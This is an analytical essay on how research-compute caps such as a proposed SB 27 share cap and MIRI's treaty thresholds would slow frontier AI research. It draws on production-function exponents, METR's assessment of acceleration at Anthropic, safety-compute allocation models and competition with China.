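Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Forecasters therefore often treat AI research as economists treat a factory, with labour and compute as the inputs. If V is the speed of research, L is labour and K is research compute, the standard model is

V ∝ L^a × K^b

The compute exponent, b, measures how strongly the speed of research depends on compute. Halving compute would halve the speed if b were 1 and make no difference if b were 0. With b at 0.5, research would continue at about 71% of its old speed. Economists call this relationship a Cobb-Douglas function. Its other exponent, a, measures how strongly research speed depends on labour.

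Ryan Greenblatt estimates both exponents in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's staff in the spring of 2026. Greenblatt's best guess is 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Because these add up to 1, research would go ten times as fast if every employee worked ten times as fast and had ten times the compute.

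Labour (L) here means working speed. A fourfold rise in L is equivalent to every employee doing everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help much less, since they would have to coordinate and would sometimes duplicate each other's work.

The invented company in Dean and Larsen's example uses 66% of its compute for capability research. A 15% cap would cut that 4.4-fold. If the cap doesn't affect labour, the slowdown is

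4.4^0.45 ≈ 1.95

so research would run at about half its old speed. Greenblatt also considers compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.3 the same cap slows research 1.6 times, and with 0.7 it slows research 2.8 times.

Other guesses fall in the same range. One group of forecasters assumed, based on interviews and surveys of AI researchers, that ten times as much experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, which implies an exponent of 0.4. In a July note from METR (2026), a researcher guessed that AI would double the overall speed of research and development at Anthropic once it made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. This implies a labour exponent of 0.55, the same as Greenblatt's. The agreement is limited evidence, because people in this small field read each other's work and none of these figures comes from an experiment in which a company cut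 its compute and measured the effect.

### When AI systems do the research

The calculation above assumes that the cap does not affect labour. This is reasonable for human researchers, who can keep thinking when they have fewer chips. But AI systems that do research need chips to run, so a cap on all research compute reduces labour as well as compute.

One forum estimate covers the extreme case in which AI does all the research and a company loses four-fifths of its compute. It uses a compute exponent of 0.5 for experiments, so having less compute for experiments slows research by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. The company can also run only a fifth as many AI researchers. Researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, so losing four-fifths of them reduces useful work by less than four-fifths. The estimate assumes that effective labour falls by a factor of 5^0.5. With a labour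 exponent of 0.5, this slows research by a further factor of 5^0.25, or about 1.5.

Together, the two effects slow research by a factor of about 3.3. The author rounded this up to 3.5, expecting experiments to matter more once research is automated and suspecting that a compute shortage would also slow each AI researcher somewhat.

If a fivefold cut slows research by a factor of 3.5, the compute exponent is about 0.78, counting both effects. The 15% cap would then slow research by a factor of about 3.2, compared with 1.95 when people do the work. Companies in late 2026 are in between, with AI agents doing a growing part of the research. The same percentage cap should therefore slow research more as automation advances, provided it counts the agents' compute. A cap that covered only training runs and experiments would not have this added effect.

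The AI Futures Project uses similar numbers for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times as fast. This implies that its speed scales with compute to the power of about 0.7.

A simulation with the group's forecasting model produced a slightly larger effect. In the median case, a tenfold cut in research compute made progress six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 3.5 and 8. If the same exponents apply to a 4.4-fold cut, progress would be about 3.2 times slower, with a range of 2.2 to 3.8. Most of the spread came from uncertainty about how fast AI software is currently improving.

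The simulation also included an effect that the two-input model leaves out. A company with less compute is limited to smaller training runs, so it needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and each improvement in algorithms is harder to find than the last. However, the simulation held compute constant for both the capped and uncapped companies from the day of the cut, whereas under a share cap like the one in SB 27, both could keep buying chips.

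### Whether labour can replace compute

In the standard model, a company can make up for any loss of compute with enough labour. After a 4.4-fold cut in compute, it would regain its old speed if its researchers became about 3.4 times as productive. But if every idea needs an experiment of a certain size, extra ideas can't be tested until compute is free.

Economists use a more general formula to describe the possibilities between these extremes. With labour and compute measured relative to their current levels, it is

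V = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ expresses how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1, labour can replace compute completely. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into the standard model. At large negative values, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame.

The table shows how much a 4.4-fold cut in compute slows research in four cases. The last column compares a capped company with an uncapped one after AI has made labour ten times as productive at both.

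| How labour and compute combine | Slowdown at current labour | Slowdown with ten times the labour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labour can replace compute completely (ρ = 1) | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Standard model (ρ near 0) | 1.95 times | 1.95 times |
| Labour is a poor replacement (ρ = −1) | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Fixed proportions | 4.4 times | 4.4 times |

As AI improves, a cap on compute loses most of its effect if labour can easily replace compute. If labour is a poor substitute, the cap becomes more effective, because researchers have far more ideas than they can test.

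A cap slows research most if labour and compute must be used in fixed proportions, but the runaway acceleration that supporters of caps fear is also least likely in that case. Even an uncapped company would already lack the compute to test its ideas, so ten times the labour wouldn't speed it up. If labour can easily replace compute, runaway acceleration is more likely and a cap does less to slow it.

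It is unclear which case is closest to the truth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts "disagree wildly" about whether a shortage of compute would block rapid self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data and the compute for running AI researchers. Greenblatt thinks the standard model is closer to the truth for changes under about 30-fold, but is less sure about larger ones. A cut from 66% to 15% is well inside that range, but AI could eventually multiply labour by much more than 30.

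### What METR found at Anthropic

Some evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI already does much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the evidence included benchmark results for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews.

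Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. In the main measurement, scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4.

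METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large role at first. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

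The two-input model can show how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms are only one source of progress, so if the pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has an exponent of 0.5, so its productivity must have risen by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times.

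Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Greenblatt's exponents give a similar result. If about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and a third from larger training runs, as Greenblatt estimates, doubling overall progress requires labour to be 5.3 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, but METR gave these polls little weight. People may feel much faster at their own tasks without improving models nearly as quickly.

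### Tadepalli's reply

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but research also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in experiment compute caused much of the speed-up and that AI itself contributed less than 50%.

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. They now have four times as many ideas to test, so each extra chip is worth more to the company. In Greenblatt's model, if the price of compute stays the same, the company maximises profit by also quadrupling its research compute. Research then becomes four times as fast, and based on the model's exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

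Compute probably gets more expensive as a company uses more of it for research. The company may have to take chips from paying customers or a training run, and it gives up more with each chip it moves. Anthropic would then have expanded its research compute less, and AI would account for more of the combined gain. But Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the most profitable increase in research compute. Tadepalli finds the second hard to believe of a company that thinks about compute constantly.

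This argument infers what Anthropic did from what a profit-seeking company should do. Spending figures partly support it. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But that total includes the cost of serving customers, and a fourfold annual increase doesn't show that research compute started growing faster in late 2025.

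METR and Tadepalli may also be dividing the credit differently. If Anthropic bought more research chips because AI had made them more useful, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole result. Tadepalli's split is more relevant to a cap, because a cap could have stopped Anthropic from buying those chips for research even if it left the AI unchanged.

### Why the dispute matters for a cap

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's finding as evidence against the view that compute strictly limits research. Labour grew faster and progress still doubled even though compute growth did not accelerate, which couldn't have happened if research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

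The inference is sound only if research compute didn't accelerate, which Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic expanded its experiments along with its labour, the same doubling could have occurred even if research badly needs both. If research does need both, a cap would be considerably more effective than Davidson's reading suggests.

The disagreement also affects METR's forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year. Tadepalli thinks this is right for a company that can keep adding research compute, but a company under a cap couldn't add as much. One Anthropic researcher had told METR that coding no longer held the work back and only ideas and compute did.

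Neither 80% nor 44% directly measures how well a cap would work. In the standard model, a 4.4-fold cut slows research by a factor of 1.95, regardless of what caused the previous year's acceleration. Tadepalli's 44% also assumes a compute exponent of 0.45, so citing it as evidence for that exponent would be circular. A cap would also limit the chips that AI labour runs on, so it could reduce part of the gain that METR attributes to AI.

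Company spending gives a rough test of the labour and compute exponents, because under the standard model a company that spends its money well divides it between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. Tadepalli notes that, on Epoch AI's estimates, companies spend less on staff than on research compute. This suggests a labour exponent below 0.55 and a compute exponent above 0.45, which would make caps more effective than Greenblatt's central values imply. The evidence is weak because it assumes that companies already know how useful each input is.

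Better data would help more. If Anthropic published its monthly compute use for experiments since the start of 2025, outsiders could check whether research compute accelerated at the same time as progress. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could feasibly publish, including how research spending is divided between staff, data, experiments and AI agents. The compute reports that Dean and Larsen propose would provide some of this data.

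### How much research the company was doing before

The 66% starting share comes from Dean and Larsen's invented example. The effect of a 15% limit depends on the real share, which may differ between companies and change from month to month.

| Research share before a 15% cap | Size of the cut | Slowdown at b = 0.3 | At b = 0.45 | At b = 0.78 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 2-fold | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
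| 50% | 3.3-fold | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 66% | 4.4-fold | 1.6 times | 1.95 times | 3.2 times |
| 75% | 5-fold | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |

If a company uses between 50% and 75% of its compute for research before the cap, the estimated slowdown depends more on the choice of exponent than on the exact share. A company that uses most of its compute to serve customers and only 30% for research would slow down much less. The same percentage cap could therefore slow one developer a lot and barely affect another.

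Anthropic expects its own compute shares to change if companies coordinate to slow down. Companies could also change their shares before a cap takes effect. A company that expects a limit next spring has a reason to do as much research as possible this winter. The measured cut would then look larger, but the company would enter the capped period with better algorithms.

Audit errors affect the forecast by misstating how much the cap reduces research compute. If a company reports using 15% of its compute for research but uses 21%, its research compute falls 3.1-fold instead of 4.4-fold. If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.45, research then slows by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.95.

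How fast progress was before the cap also matters. If METR is right that Anthropic is advancing at twice its earlier pace, a 1.95-fold slowdown would return the company roughly to its pace before October 2025, which many people already considered dangerous.

Forecasters have been badly wrong about the pace itself. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which under Greenblatt's model speeds up overall progress by less than a fifth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate for October was about 2 times. The model's exponents may have been right, but its results can only be as good as the labour estimate it uses.

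### From slower research to a later date

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The AI Futures Project supports caps and has advised a sponsor of SB 27, so it has an interest in showing that they work. But the estimate is not very favorable to caps, since the group thinks a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. It wants governments to use the time to put stronger measures in place.

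The length of a delay depends on both the slowdown and the time remaining. Suppose an uncapped company is one year away from a dangerous capability. If the cap makes progress 1.95 times slower for the whole period, the company needs 23 months, a delay of 11 months. If progress is 3.2 times slower, the delay is more than two years.

These figures assume that research speed stays constant, but the company keeps buying chips. If its total compute quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending has, research speeds up with or without the cap. With that growth, and with labour and the difficulty of new ideas held constant, the delays shrink to about 7 and 10 months.

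Growth in compute also sets an upper limit on the delay. After a 4.4-fold cut, a company whose compute quadruples annually has as much research compute as it had about 13 months earlier. Its research compute then grows along the same path as before, 13 months late. But the company has better algorithms and AI models than it had 13 months ago, so it should never fall more than 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap.

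This limit depends on how fast the company's compute grows, but not on the compute exponent or on whether labour can replace compute. If compute tripled each year, as Josh You says OpenAI's spending has, the limit would be about 16 months. Compute grows somewhat faster than spending because chips get cheaper, so the true limits are probably a little shorter. They would be longer if the cap discouraged investors, so that the company bought fewer chips, or if the regulator lowered the percentage over time.

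The one-year estimate is thus close to the most a fixed 15% cap could achieve at recent rates of growth. SB 27 would also start its cap in April, three months later than Dean and Larsen assume, so the cap would have less time to work if an explosion is near. The bill's waiting period for new models could add its own delay.

### Limiting the growth of compute

A rule that stopped research compute from growing would have a very different effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which comes from outside the AI Futures Project, estimates how slower compute growth would affect the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. This length has grown exponentially along with compute. The paper concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of task length, because companies need compute both for training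 and for finding better algorithms.

The researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The length of tasks the models could complete rose with training compute in about the same way in both families, as the theory predicts. The researchers then applied the theory to a forecast in which the growth of OpenAI's compute slows. In that projection, AI that can complete month-long tasks arrives seven years later than it would if the current trend continued.

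Under this theory, a fixed share cap would cause a one-time setback, since research compute would soon be growing as fast as before. A fixed research budget would eventually bring progress close to a halt. But the theory assumes that software alone can't drive an explosion. If AI researchers can improve algorithms ever faster on a fixed number of chips, progress could continue under the budget, and seven years would be far too long an estimate for a comparable slowdown.

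Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR's main measurement was also based on, and calculated that this acceleration would happen if each one-point gain made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, and thought this figure had been rising.

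They published this in September, before METR's assessment. Davidson regards METR's finding as moderate evidence for an explosion, but thinks either outcome is still possible. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to multiply the pace of progress by two to three.

If progress starts to feed on itself, the delay depends heavily on when the cap begins. Suppose an explosion would take two months without a cap. Slowing it by a factor of 3.2 would add only a little over four months. A cap imposed a year earlier, while people still did much of the research, could gain more time even if it slowed each day's work less.

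Even if everyone agreed on the compute exponent, a forecaster who wanted to turn slower research into a date would also have to know how quickly algorithms are improving and how much improvement a dangerous capability still requires. Epoch AI warns that some estimates of the pace of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if researchers relaxed doubtful statistical assumptions. The improvement still required is even harder to measure, because it depends on which capability the regulator has in mind. An AI that can help an amateur make a biological weapon may arrive well before one that can replace a company's researchers, and a cap that delays the second by a year could come too late to delay the first.

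## Setting the first number

SB 27 leaves its research percentage blank, and the legislators who fill it in will have to work backwards from the slowdown they want. If cutting research compute by a factor of c slows research by a factor of c^b, where b is the compute exponent, then slowing research by a factor of S requires a cut of

c = S^(1/b)

The table shows the cap that would halve the pace (S = 2) for a company that now uses 66% of its compute for research, and for one that uses 50%.

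| Compute exponent | Cut needed to halve the pace | Cap, starting from 66% | Cap, starting from 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 3.2-fold | 21% | 16% |
| 0.45 | 4.7-fold | 14% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 6.5% | 5% |

These figures are illustrative, since the 66% is for an invented company and the exponents are guesses. Greenblatt supplied 0.45 and 0.3, and 0.6 is a rough value for a company where AI agents already do part of the research.

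The required cut is very sensitive to the exponent. Halving the exponent squares the cut, so it rises from 3.2-fold to 10-fold between the first row and the last. A less ambitious target narrows the range of cuts. To slow research to two-thirds of its pace, a company starting from 66% would need a cap between 17% and 34%.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal would leave 5% of compute for research. That would more than halve the pace even at an exponent of 0.3, provided no capability work was done under the other categories.

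### Too loose or too tight

A legislator who chooses 14% because 0.45 is the best guess could set the cap too high or too low. The next table shows how much each cap would slow a company that starts from 66%.

| Cap | If the exponent is 0.3 | If it is 0.45 | If it is 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 21% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 14% | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 6.5% | 2.0 times | 2.8 times | 4.0 times |

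If the cap is too loose, dangerous AI arrives sooner than planned and safety researchers have less time to prepare. If it is too tight, people wait longer for useful models, companies lose revenue, and foreign competitors gain ground.

A cap that is too tight is usually easier to correct than one that is too loose. The regulator can raise the percentage, and the company can resume its experiments with the same chips and staff, although nobody gets the lost months back. If the cap is too loose, the regulator can lower it, but companies keep the algorithms they found in the meantime, and no regulator can recall a dangerous model that someone has stolen. A very strict cap can be an exception, because it might drive researchers abroad for good or provoke a backlash in which the legislature repeals the whole law.

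A cap that is too tight will also be noticed sooner than one that is too loose, because companies will complain within weeks. If the cap is too loose, there may be no clear warning until a company has built the model that the cap was supposed to delay.

Suppose the choice is between 14% and 6.5%. Let p be the chance that the exponent is as low as 0.3, H the harm from having chosen 14% in that case, and W the waste from having chosen 6.5% in every other case. The stricter cap is better if

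p × H > (1 − p) × W

If p is 25%, the harm has to be more than three times the waste. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone will readily accept that it is, while someone who expects ordinary accidents may not. Better estimates of the exponent would therefore settle only part of the disagreement about the number.

A regulator adds a safety margin by setting the legal cap below the one that the best estimate supports. This makes the cap less likely to be too loose, but it also blocks some harmless research. Separate margins can add up quickly. A regulator who starts from the cautious 6.5% and subtracts six percentage points for possible audit errors is left with 0.5%, which is close to a ban. The exponent is unlikely to be at its lowest plausible value in the same year that the auditors make their largest error, so it makes more sense to set a single margin based on both uncertainties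 together.

### Why MIRI chose 1e24 FLOP

MIRI's draft treaty has a large safety margin. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. A low limit would forgo a great deal of value and a high one would be very dangerous, but nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

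MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. Scaling laws can forecast a model's prediction error, but someone still has to work out what that error means for abilities such as doing AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving fast. MIRI therefore calls its limit "a gamble" that 1e24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins.

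MIRI chose a low number partly because the models of 2025 already seemed close to having some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

The number also allows for a delay of one to two years before the treaty takes effect, as MIRI imagined. MIRI cites an estimate that each year algorithms need about a third as much compute as the year before to get the same result. By the time the treaty took effect, a run of 1e24 FLOP would achieve what took 3e24 to 9e24 FLOP with older methods. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall within that range, so the limit might still permit new models about as good as them. A 1e24 FLOP run would cost around a million dollars,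 which many startups could afford.

Older models need a separate rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 1e24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prohibits using more than 1e23 FLOP to train these models further. Otherwise a developer could start from a strong existing model and use the whole allowance to improve it.

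### Why the cluster threshold is 16 H100s

The cluster threshold is meant to make it impractically slow to break the run limit on unmonitored chips. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second in the common 16-bit number format. If 16 of them run at half of that speed, they perform

16 × 9.9e14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9e15 FLOP per second

At that rate, 1e24 FLOP takes about 1.3e8 seconds, or four years. A run of 5e26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs when MIRI published its draft, would take about 2,000 years.

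MIRI's own figure for 1e24 FLOP is two years, because it assumes a less precise 8-bit format, which doubles the chips' speed. Two years is the safer figure for planning inspections, since developers train in 8-bit and the draft counts those operations in full.

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would own that many. A lower threshold would affect more ordinary users and be harder to enforce. MIRI thinks inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects real difficulty below 100. It concedes that even the 16-chip threshold probably can't be monitored reliably, but says the treaty might have to lower it to eight.

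One critic thought this limit far too strict, because runs of 5e26 FLOP had not caused a catastrophe and a permitted cluster would need 2,000 years to complete such a run, longer than any plausible ban would last. The critic suggested allowing 64 H100s. Even with algorithms ten times as efficient, a cluster of that size would need about 50 years to match the frontier.

MIRI replied that the cluster rule has to protect a limit of 1e24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower than 5e26 FLOP. A cluster of 64 H100s could break that limit in a year, or in six months with 8-bit training, and a secret project could plausibly last that long. This answers the objection to the cluster rule, but the dispute is now over whether the limit on training runs should be so low. The gap looks like a sensible safety margin if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, because in less than six years 1e24 FLOP could then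 train a model as capable as 5e26 FLOP can today. But MIRI also wants to ban the research that produces such improvements. If that ban worked well, much of the margin would be unnecessary, and the world would give up useful models to guard against a danger that the ban had already reduced.

The limit is also far below the thresholds in existing law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Governments would prohibit models that are too small to fall under the strictest duties in these laws. Supporters of the treaty answer that legislators chose those numbers for political reasons, without much analysis of safety. That may be true, but MIRI admits that its own number is also a judgement.

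### Who should give up compute for safety research

A research-share cap frees compute but doesn't determine who gets it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies the related question of whether the compute should come from capability research or from customers when a regulator wants a company to do more safety research.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company during the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, which means a compute exponent of 0.5. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every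 later risk. If R is the risk added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−R)

Gan assumes P is 75% at full speed, a figure from one of the AI Futures Project's worked examples, and also tries 25%. The regulator tries to minimize P under two constraints. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

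In the main case, the best fixed split takes all the extra safety compute from customers. Their share falls from 45% to about 35%, safety research rises to about 15%, and capability research stays at 50%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the company does most of the safety research early, when it can protect against more of the later danger, the probability falls to 51%. If the risk starts at 25% instead of 75%, doing most of the safety research early reduces it to 14%.

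This result holds even though taking compute from capability research has an extra safety benefit, because it delays dangerous models and gives safety researchers more time. In Gan's comparison, a percentage point taken from capability research reduces risk 25% more than a point taken from customers, but customers lose 68% more in services. Gan assumes that once the company finishes developing its most capable AI, it no longer needs capability research and can give that compute to customers, raising their share to 95%. Slower research therefore makes customers wait longer for both the better models and the extra compute.

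The answer changes with the assumptions:

- If customers can't use the freed compute after development ends, slowing research costs them much less, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research.
- If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, a small cut barely delays the finish, and capability research is again the cheaper source.
- The same is true if the compute exponent is below 0.31, close to Greenblatt's lower value.
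- Larger sacrifices favour cutting research too, because each further unit of compute taken from customers hurts them more.

The available figures for companies fall on both sides of the 64% line. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and 60% of Anthropic's. But Anthropic's financial statements show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those statements that Anthropic should take the safety compute from capability research. The 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

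By Gan's numbers, moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety research lowers R by about 0.041 near the best fixed split. Moving it to customers instead, as a simple research cap might do, lowers R by only about 0.008. On these figures, a cap would reduce risk much more if the law reserved part of the freed compute for safety research. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would by itself increase risk, because the company would spend longer with dangerous models and learn too little to make up for it.

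Gan calls the results conditional, and the risk figures come from supporters of caps. Also, the model represents a rival only by the rule that nothing may arrive more than 12 months late.

### Competition with China

The most common objection to a national cap is that a rival country would overtake the one that adopts it. Thiessen (2026) argues in a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, that a freeze on AI development would give China the advantage. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks AI differs from Cold War missiles because a country with too few missiles could build more, but if AI improves itself, other countries may never catch up with the leader.

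This objection is strongest against a complete halt. MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, puts the American lead in models at six to nine months.

A slowdown is different because the faster country can give up some speed and still keep pace. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the important American lead is in chips, where the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Freedom Frequency estimates the ratio at seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also argued that total compute mattered more than the gap between the best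 models.

Each company's advantage is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could use that surplus for safety and security and still match the Chinese lab. The United States as a whole could also run far more AI workers. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else.

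Parrack adds that a slower pace may not delay progress much in practice, because OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

The 3.5-fold compute advantage limits how strict a cap can be if a government insists on matching China's research speed. If both labs use 66% of their compute for research, the American lab can reduce its share to about 19% before it has less research compute than the Chinese lab. Halving its pace at an exponent of 0.45 requires a 14% cap, which would leave it at about 88% of the Chinese lab's speed. A six-month lead would then last about four years. At an exponent of 0.3, halving its pace requires a 6.5% cap, and the lead would be gone in under two years. The American lab could halve its pace and still be faster than the Chinese lab only if the exponent is above about 0.55.

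These calculations assume that each lab makes its own discoveries and that the ratio of compute stays the same. These assumptions could fail in several ways.

**China could pool its compute.** Parrack considers the possibility that China combines its chips in one project while American companies remain separate. If the United States has nine times China's compute, China has at most a tenth of the world's total, which is close to OpenAI's estimated share at the end of 2025. A pooled Chinese project could then have nearly as much compute as a leading American developer, and a cap that cut the American developer's research 4.7-fold would leave that developer far behind the Chinese project. The United States would need either a way to combine its companies' research or a looser cap.

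**Export controls could fail.** The American advantage depends partly on rules that limit China's access to advanced chips. If the ratio fell from nine to three, a typical American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5-fold to about 1.2-fold, and almost any useful cap would make it slower than its Chinese counterpart. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls, says those labs have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes.

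**China could copy American work.** Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. Parrack warns that theft of models or research secrets could erase the American lead overnight, and wants companies to use the time gained by slowing down to improve their security.

Copying may explain why American labs are only months ahead despite having so much more compute. If they do research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should keep growing unless others copy them. Chinese labs that depend on copying would also slow down when American labs did, since they would have less to copy. That makes a cap less risky while China is behind, but it is little help in predicting what happens once a Chinese lab has caught up and has to make its own discoveries.

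*America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, points out that people demand a global agreement because they fear China would otherwise overtake the United States. A research-share cap offers some protection against this because American companies can keep buying chips. If a Chinese lab came close, the government could lift the cap and the companies could move those chips to research. That would work only if American intelligence agencies noticed in time, and a Chinese lab that used its best model only for its own research would have little reason to announce the model.

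## Tightening, loosening and ending a cap

A cap that never changes gets weaker, so a government will need to tighten a cap more often than it may need to lift one in an emergency. Under a run limit, better algorithms let developers build stronger models with the same number of operations. Under a research-share cap, a company that buys more chips can do more research with the same percentage of its compute.

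### How algorithms erode a run limit

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a regulator can hold the effective compute of the largest lawful run constant only by dividing the limit by g every year. After t years, a limit that started at C₀ has to be

C = C₀ / g^t

Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates of g between 3 and 60. The table applies this range to MIRI's limit of 1e24 FLOP and adds g = 10 for comparison.

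| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | 3.3e23 | 1.1e23 | 3.7e22 |
| 10-fold | 1e23 | 1e22 | 1e21 |
| 60-fold | 1.7e22 | 2.8e20 | 4.6e18 |

At the rate MIRI uses, 16 H100s could perform 3.7e22 FLOP in about four weeks and 4.6e18 FLOP in about five minutes. The smaller number is well below what the inventors of the transformer used in 2017, and no government could enforce a limit that low. The true value of g therefore largely determines whether a run limit can last for years or only months.

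The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure the compute a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy, which tends to give low figures and leaves out what developers gain later from reinforcement learning. Others measure the compute a model needs to reach a given score on tests of reasoning or programming. Those estimates tend to be higher because they include gains from better data, better reinforcement learning and anything else that raises scores.

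The high estimates also include copying. A developer can match last year's best score with little compute by training on the outputs of last year's best model, but this doesn't work for capabilities that no model has yet. A figure near 60 may therefore describe how fast the compute needed for existing abilities falls, while a lower figure is probably a better guide to how fast developers can reach new abilities under a limit. The estimates also depend on the size of the run, since some improvements help large runs much more than small ones.

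A run limit alone would slow algorithmic progress only somewhat, because most experiments would still be legal. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms, so most progress would continue even if training runs stopped growing. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

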